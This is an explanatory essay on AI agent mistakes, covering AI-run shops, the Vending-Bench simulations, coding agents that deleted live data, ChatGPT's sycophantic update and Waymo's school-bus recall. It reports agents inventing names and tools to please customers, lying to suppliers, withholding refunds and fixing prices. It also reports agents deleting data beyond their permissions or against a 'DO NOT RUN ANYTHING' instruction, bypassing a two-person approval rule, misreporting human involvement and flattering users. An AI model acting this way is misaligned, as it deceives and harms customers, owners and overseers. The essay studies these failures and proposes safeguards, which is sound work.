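Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The model chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers, kept notes and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

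Claudius couldn't move goods, so Andon Labs staff restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the model. Its e-mail tool couldn't send real e-mails, and the customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

The shop lost money. Anthropic's published instructions omit the starting sum, and its graph of the loss gives no total, but the individual deals were small. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even though the staff refrigerator next to the shop had the same drink for free. The steepest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

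These blunders mostly hurt the shop. But Claudius also made false statements. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It claimed to have discussed restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person worked there, and to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

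A false statement is a moral mistake if the speaker is deceiving someone, but a blunder if the speaker has only lost track of the facts. Claudius seems mostly to have lost track. When employees pointed out that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, which would be odd if it had been lying.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, contains clearer cases of deception. An Andon Labs employee asked an agent running on the model gpt-oss-20b who made sure that prices were fair, and the agent described a pricing team. When he asked for names, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had none and should not make up real ones, but then gave him four. Another agent, running on GPT-5, claimed to have a program that filled a shopping cart on Amazon. When an employee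 accused it of lying, it denied this and gave the program's name and inputs. Andon Labs found that in practically all the deception it saw, an agent invented something to please a customer.

People stopped most of these mistakes before they did much harm. During a "happy hour", one agent offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 and sold a customer $50,000 of shop credit for $1,000. After another customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. Staff also reviewed outgoing e-mails and stopped one in which an agent tried to license algorithms from MIT. The seven machines made a little over $14,000 in total sales, and none made a meaningful profit.

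### New tools and a chief executive

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. The designers also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

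Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI agent named Seymour Cash, to stop Claudius giving things away. The number of discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency towards customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

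Claudius had mostly stopped selling at a loss, but it was still gullible. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans this. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, so this was a small moral mistake as well as a bad offer. Before Cash had a name, Claudius held a vote on what to call the chief executive, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for this name, and then proposed "Big Mihir" instead. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in and give the job to Cash, as they had planned.

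All these customers worked for Anthropic, which had built the model. The company then gave a machine to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had less reason to go easy on the agent. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

### A boutique and a café

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how the office refrigerator led, within a year, to AI-run shops and cafés that serve the public. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. With a budget of $100,000, Luna signed a lease, negotiated with suppliers and hired staff, according to *World's first AI store manager*.

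The same month, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. Human baristas served the customers. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, including some setup costs.

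PYMNTS reported the café's boom that week in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but it didn't last. By November, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), the café was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The San Francisco store was also losing money.

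Most of these were blunders again, and Andon Labs paid for them. A budget limits the owner's losses but not the harm an agent can do to other people. In August Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Many human managers would have fired the worker sooner, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. An agent that forgets its own rules could as easily fire someone who had kept them, and losing a job does more harm than overpaying for a can of cola.

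These stories may also make mistakes seem more common than they are. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except to market Andon Labs. A company that benefits from attention has little reason to hide an entertaining mistake, while a month of competent shopkeeping might never reach the news.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench, which predates the office shop. In the second version, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and the published score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The goal is to end up with as much money as possible. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can e-mail one another.

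Anthropic's 2026 models behaved very differently from the generous Claudius. The table lists them in order of release. Much of it comes from *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), two posts by Andon Labs, which made the test.

| Model | Score when running alone | Conduct, alone or in competition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organised a cartel |
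| Claude Opus 4.7 | Still the record in June 2026 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Much lower than Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often; none of the earlier lies |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, broke truces, ignored complaints |

Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying over 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It was also buying from the supplier's competitors, and it got a 40% discount by lying, according to Claude World. Inc. reports that when Opus 4.6 reviewed its year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among the strategies that had worked. In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic's published safety assessment of the model, the *System Card* (2026), described it as "a well-aligned model".

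Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law, but later proposed minimum prices. It then broke 11 agreements with its rivals. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 secretly abandoned one with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and waited a week before telling Kimi K3.

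OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played the same game. Every model was buying drinks at $1.50. Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

But dishonesty doesn't guarantee a good score. In one series of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, yet in the Arena it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5.5 had earlier beaten Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics". Altman was praising his own company's product, but Andon Labs also found that GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices.

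The models often recognized that no real person was losing money. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". People do things in games that they wouldn't do in real life, so these results may exaggerate how badly a model would treat a real customer. But Fable 5 also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" before proposing it. And it refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to, which is hard to explain if it thought nothing in the game mattered. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, rather than misconduct that does the most harm.

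According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, argues that nobody has established that models can separate a simulation from real business as people do with video games. Reports of the real shops show little of the ruthlessness seen in the simulations, but the shops mostly used other models, so the reports don't settle the question.

### Why profit can reward dishonesty

Suppose a customer pays $3 for a drink that turns out to be spoiled. A refund lowers the shop's balance by $3, while ignoring the complaint costs nothing unless the customer can retaliate. The customer's $3 loss isn't counted in the score. Lying to suppliers can pay even better. A shop that buys 500 units a month at $1 each would save $2,400 a year if a lie got it a 40% discount. For comparison, Opus 4.6 finished the game with $8,017.

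Honest shopkeepers are also tempted to lie, but they usually want to stay in business the following year. The simulation ends after twelve months, so a lie has no consequence if it would only have lost the shop its best supplier in month thirteen. Price-fixing harms customers, who may never find out about it. When Opus 4.8 joined a price-fixing agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

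A better score would subtract what customers and suppliers lose through the agent's misconduct. The agent would then gain nothing by not paying the refund, and an added penalty would leave it worse off than if it had paid. Designers can do this in a simulation because they have a record of every message, but in a real shop someone has to discover the lie first.

Taking the Vending-Bench test doesn't change a model. The danger comes when developers train a model on tasks scored the same way, or use the scores to choose among models. Claudius was also told to make a profit, but it gave away tungsten cubes, so the instruction alone evidently doesn't make a model swindle people. Claudius may have been harmless partly because it was incompetent, much as a toddler is harmless partly because it is weak.

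### Who learned from the mistakes

In the office shop, an employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Nobody was retraining Claudius on its sales, so it could retain a lesson only in its notes or in the limited amount of text it could process at once. Mona had the same problem. An Andon Labs employee told the Associated Press that when an old order drops out of that text, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past", which may explain the gloves. Christiano's limit on losses depends on retraining, which did not happen here, so although the stakes were low, there was no reason to expect the average loss from a mistake to fall.

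The designers learned from Claudius's mistakes. After it sold items below cost and promised impossible delivery dates, they showed it the cost of each item and made it look up delivery dates. The second phase also used newer models, which Anthropic had not trained specifically for shopkeeping, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from correcting these mistakes rather than from better models. Either way, the change was closer to replacing a shopkeeper and rewriting the instructions than to a shopkeeper learning from experience.

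Developers can also train a model for business. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with agents that try to exploit it. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and left it out for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that honesty in agentic work improved markedly.

The new model was also easier to cheat. In Vending-Bench it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also paid suppliers about twice as much. Its score suffered too because, at the highest setting, it reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. But *Opus 4.8 Part 2* argues that dropping the business training had a downside, because a model needs to learn to deal with adversaries.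 A learner driver whose parent always takes over before trouble starts misses similar practice.

Opus 4.8's better conduct may not have come from better values. When it turned down a dishonest scheme, it usually seemed to be trying to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered the risk that a competitor might report it, decided that the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices, and went ahead.

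The improvement also didn't last. Fable 5 was lying to suppliers again less than two weeks after Andon Labs praised Opus 4.8 for stopping. In July Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs published its results five days later, including the invented quotes and the 11 broken agreements. The two companies tested the model in different settings, so both findings could be correct.

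## AI agents that deleted real data

The AI shopkeepers could rarely lose more than a modest budget of their owners' money. But to save time, programmers often let an agent work on their own computers with their own passwords, so it can change or delete almost anything they can.

An agent's permissions are the files, accounts, money and machines it may use. They limit how much damage one mistake can do, much as a child's strength does, but an owner can widen or narrow them in a minute. Narrowing them doesn't make the agent less clever. The same model can rewrite an entire program in one folder and be unable to open the folder next to it. But owners often don't know how much access they have given an agent.

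### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to track bookings, customers and vehicles. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on Friday, 24 April 2026 (the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

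The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try out changes. When a login there didn't work, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (roughly an online hard disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. This required a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

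The volume held the live data. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping his customers piece together the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Crane believed that the newer backups had gone too, because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself. Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". But in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has asked for any. Railway recovered the database, though Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy it used. Crane announced the recovery on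 Monday, and the data was back "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane could not have arranged this rescue himself, and for at least the first 30 hours Railway couldn't tell him whether it was possible. Another Railway customer was less fortunate. In a support thread, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, the customer explains that an agent connected a new program to the live database instead of an empty one, and the program overwrote the live data. The customer was on a cheap plan without backups. Railway sent an automated reply that it doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions like this".

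The agent blundered by wiping the live database instead of a test one. It also went beyond what it had permission to do, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and Crane had made the token for another purpose. That would have been a moral mistake even if the volume had contained only test data.

It is less clear whether the agent also broke an explicit instruction. Its rules prohibited guessing, and prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that stores earlier versions of files, and deleting a volume isn't a git command, although the rule was clearly meant to prevent destructive actions the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it said it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The agent wrote it after the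 deletion, in reply to a question that invited an admission of guilt, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, and the command the agent sent to Railway is better evidence.

### A test copy full of links

In September a developer using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reported losing about 48,000 files. He was repairing software that analyses old stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The agent finished ten of its eleven tasks without trouble.

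The last task was to rebuild the test copy, which he called the mirror. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the developer's real files, and the script followed each link and deleted what it found there.

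The script deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, which was meant to be deleted, and 48,218 were files the developer wanted. The script also damaged the folder where git kept the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents were gone, and the developer had no up-to-date copy anywhere else. After the script ended, the agent told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

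The script deleted an average of 468 wanted files a second for 103 seconds. Someone waiting for a light to come on takes about a quarter of a second to press a button, and the script would have deleted about 117 files in that time. A parent and a learner driver need two seconds between them to notice a danger and react, long enough for the script to delete over 900. Someone who had to read a line of output, wonder why it mentioned the wrong folder and find the right key to stop the script might take ten seconds, during which it would have deleted nearly 4,700.

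In September, a person watching could have saved most of the files by stopping the script early. At PocketOS, one command deleted everything, so a person could only have stepped in before the agent sent it, just as adults at Richneck could only have stepped in before the armed six-year-old fired.

The September agent deleted files that its user had told it to leave alone. It apparently mistook the links for ordinary folders and meant to delete only the old copy, so this was a blunder rather than a moral mistake. A more obedient agent with the same misunderstanding would have run the same script. Stricter instructions could not have helped here, though they might have at PocketOS.

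All these figures come from the developer. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that the original Reddit post has disappeared, and Antipov writes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

### The same mistake elsewhere

More incidents in 2026 followed a similar course. In July, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a tool that empties a scratch database before using it, but gave the tool the live database instead. This reset all 22 tables, though the developer could recover most of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access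 to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

In November, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reports that he recovered them through Dropbox.

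In each case, someone gave an agent an ordinary task and access to the live copy of their data. The best-known cases involve Claude, but other companies' agents have done similar things. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex writes that it was supposed to delete unnecessary files from one project but deleted 700 gigabytes from across the drive. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's Antigravity describes losing decades of photographs and financial records.

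Most of these seem to be blunders. In the clearest breach of an instruction, which Crane recounts, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged this and then ran more commands. The security company Adversa AI includes this case in its list of nine times that a coding agent destroyed data over fourteen months. It estimates that users had switched off the safeguards in about half of them. The model usually had the right aim, such as clearing out temporary files, and a technical mistake in its command caused the damage.

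### Counting the accidents

Cyera, which sells data security, has published a much larger count. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), by Ehud Halamish and Vladimir Tokarev, starts from 7,246 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026. The reports came from incident databases, the security press, safety research and online discussions among programmers. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted them, and the team reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Deletions of data or code account for 65 cases and leaks of data or passwords for 22.

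The count is best treated as a vendor's collection of accidents, since Cyera benefits if companies worry about them. Its categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188, perhaps because some cases fit two categories. One example is a Sears chatbot whose customer records were public because of badly configured storage, which hardly counts as an agent's action. A month after Crane announced that the PocketOS data had been recovered, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that some of it was permanently lost.

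Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, when more companies were adopting coding agents. But more agents could cause more accidents even if each agent became more careful, and we can't tell from a collection of accidents how often agents do the same work safely. Companies may also hide their accidents, as Halamish and Tokarev suspect, while a developer with a dramatic story can reach a million readers. Some of the stories are also wrong. One developer blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping unsaved work, then discovered that the cause was a tool the developer had built and left running.

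### A million ordinary actions

To find out what agents usually do, researchers need a sample that isn't limited to accidents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's API, through which other companies' programs use Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an e-mail. Claude then judged how risky each call was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo it.

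| Kind of tool call | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Made by an agent with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% |
| Made with a person involved in some way | 73% |
| Irreversible, such as an e-mail to a customer | 0.8% |

These figures suggest that the typical action is very different from the one at PocketOS. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions, though users presumably wanted most of them. The reported share of actions with a person involved is probably too high, because Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

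The study also can't rule out disasters that are rare per call but still happen often. If one tool call in a million destroyed something valuable, a sample of this size would contain one such call on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Yet a service handling a billion calls daily would cause a thousand such disasters a day.

Reversibility is also hard to judge from a single call. Anthropic looked at each call without the rest of the agent's work, and a command to clear out an old test copy looks harmless unless you know about the links. Whether someone can undo a deletion depends on backups that the agent, and sometimes the owner, doesn't know about. Crane didn't know for days whether his deletion could be undone.

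To study how people supervise agents, Anthropic analyzed whole sessions of Claude Code. By default, the user has to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

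That is a sensible way to catch an agent that is slowly writing the wrong program, but it would not have saved PocketOS's data, and it would have saved only some of the files in September. The most common reason for interrupting Claude, in 32% of cases, was to give it missing technical information or correct it, which is closer to giving advice than to stopping a harmful action just in time.

People also supervise difficult work less. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in 67% for the most complex tasks. Approving each of several hundred steps is tedious. The longest 0.1% of turns also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The data ends in early 2026, so it may understate how much freedom agents have now.

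### Five remedies

Crane, Railway and most of the commentators recommend much the same protections. Each of them would have prevented a different part of the damage:

| Remedy | At PocketOS | In September |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A token that worked only for web addresses could not have deleted a volume | An agent that could only read the originals could not have deleted them |
| Separate test and live systems | The agent would have found no token for the live system | The mirror would have contained copies instead of links |
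| Approval before destructive actions | Crane could have refused a deletion he had not asked for | The developer would have had to spot the fault in the script |
| Delayed deletion | Crane could have undone it himself | The files would still have been in a recycle bin |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Crane could have restored Friday's data on Friday | A current copy on another machine would have replaced the files |

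Narrow permissions work even if the agent misunderstands everything, whereas a written rule works only if the agent realises that it applies and follows it. Crane makes this point about the rules in Cursor's instructions, which he calls "advisory, not enforcing".

People give agents wide permissions partly because narrow ones are a nuisance. When Claude Code stopped work on its own, 12% of the time it needed a missing password or some other access. Someone who has answered ten such requests in an afternoon will be tempted to give the agent access to everything. Sometimes people do this without knowing it. Crane complained that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also had tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admitted that its website didn't make the choice obvious.

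Keeping test and live systems apart protects against an agent that is wrong about which system it is working in, as the agents were in April and July, but only if the systems are actually separate. The September mirror was supposed to be separate, but its 614 links gave access to the original. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without an additional Linux system, and the developer was using Windows.

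Requiring approval is the closest equivalent to a parent physically stopping a child. Crane wants a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the name of the volume, would stop a hurried person but not an agent, which can type. A message to the owner's phone is better. Even human approval can fail if the agent has the permissions of someone who doesn't need approval. In one of Adversa AI's cases, an agent inherited an engineer's special permissions and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve a change.

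People also get used to approving requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but a person who says yes thirteen times for every no will probably start to skim. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action. A compromise would be to require it only for irreversible ones. If those are 0.8% of actions, as Anthropic's figures suggest, an agent that makes 500 tool calls a day would need approval for about four of them, few enough for someone to read properly. But it is hard to identify the right four, and the September script might not have been among them.

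Delayed deletion requires less foresight, because people only have to notice the mistake afterwards. Railway already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume if a customer used the button on its website, but commands sent by programs took effect at once. Railway changed this within days of the incident. Crane noticed his loss and told Railway within ten minutes. But if an agent deletes something on a Friday afternoon and the company's staff don't return until Monday, the 48 hours will have passed. A delay also doesn't help if the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it, as happened to the Railway customer without backups.

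A backup also protects against overwriting if the agent can't reach it. The September developer had a history of his project, but it was on the same disk, and the script overwrote that too. Baude's notes survived because Dropbox had kept them somewhere else. A backup's age matters as much as its location. With a copy from the previous night, PocketOS would have had at most a day of bookings to reconstruct on Saturday morning, instead of three months.

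### What a backup can't restore

Restoring the data doesn't undo all the harm. Crane's customers got their records back on Monday, but they had already spent Saturday doing emergency work by hand, and some of the people waiting for cars probably went elsewhere.

Other mistakes have no copy to restore. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can change it, but a patient can't replace a published medical history, and deleting the page doesn't make readers forget it. An agent that sends a customer a false accusation of fraud can apologize, but the customer will still have read the accusation. A bank can reverse some payments, but a trading loss is usually permanent. Halamish and Tokarev mention an agent built on GPT-5 that lost 62% of its trading funds in 17 days.

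Physical harm is the hardest to undo. The riskiest groups of actions in Anthropic's sample included requests to move reactive chemicals around a laboratory, such as containers of metallic sodium, which can explode in water. Anthropic can't tell how many such actions were simulated. In a real laboratory, a 48-hour delay before the agent's commands take effect might give a chemist time to cancel a dangerous one, but restoring the agent's files from a backup would not undo an explosion.

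## The same mistake made by every copy: a ChatGPT update and Waymo's cars

One toddler's biting doesn't make toddlers in other families bite. Each child has its own faults, and adults have to correct them one child at a time. The copies of an AI model all share the same weights, so if one copy has a fault, they all do. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database harmed one company and its customers, but a faulty update to a popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people in two days. Weakness, supervision and forgiveness don't explain this difference, because they concern a single learner.

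### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

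A chatbot that praises a terrible plan deceives someone who may act on the praise. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the flattering replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". They were therefore moral mistakes, though mostly small ones.

The fault came from training, in which OpenAI rates a model's replies using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like replies that agree with them, so the new signal partly rewarded agreement.

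OpenAI had also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of a user and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Why the tests didn't stop it

The update did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI then tried it on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, but this update harmed the users themselves. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

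Some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' vague unease, which it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured whether people liked the replies, which was roughly what the new training signal had rewarded. Similarly, asking children how much they like their babysitter won't tell a parent whether the babysitter gives them too many sweets.

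By Sunday, after watching how people used the new version for two days, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it reduced much of the bad effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, replacing the faulty version with the earlier one. This took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also changed its release rules. Deception, unreliability or personality problems can now block a release even if the measurements look good, and hands-on testers' opinions count for more. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Under these rules, OpenAI would have been more likely to listen to the uneasy testers in April, but someone at the company still has to decide how much unease is enough to stop a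 release.

### How much harm the update did

Nobody knows how many people the update harmed. OpenAI gave no estimate in either account, and one would be hard to make, because a man who quits his job after ChatGPT praises the idea might have quit anyway.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." That user was testing the model, but someone who was really starving could have received the same reply.

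Other reports describe people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, points out that nobody knows how common such cases are, and that they began before the April update, which made things much worse. So the rollback probably returned users to a model with a milder form of the same fault.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for a school bus and then drove past it.

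Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to make room.

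The car incorrectly registered that it was in the way, which was a blunder. But it also prioritized clearing the road over waiting while children might be crossing, which is closer to a moral mistake. Waymo's correction changed that priority.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first case Waymo later traced to it happened on 22 September, and its engineers identified the behaviour in October. All 3,067 affected cars had corrected software by 17 November, so nobody had to bring a car in when Waymo filed the formal recall in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

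All 3,067 cars had the fault, but it rarely showed. They received twelve citations, about one for every 256 cars. NHTSA wrote in October 2025 that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles over the period when the citations occurred. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take a century to drive that far. The true rate of illegal passes was probably higher, because not every one leads to a citation.

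NHTSA had opened its first investigation after learning of a single incident, and it reasoned from the fleet's mileage that similar ones had very likely happened before. This is a good inference about identical copies, though we would learn very little about other teenagers from one who drove past a school bus.

### Violations after the correction

The Austin school district had counted at least 19 violations by December, according to Good Morning America's *Waymo issue voluntary software recall after close calls*, and nobody had reported an injury. In one, a car stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

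By mid-January 2026 Austin's count had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had already asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school, and in January it was asking again. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, had asked the company whether it would agree to that first request, as Topka's e-mail shows.

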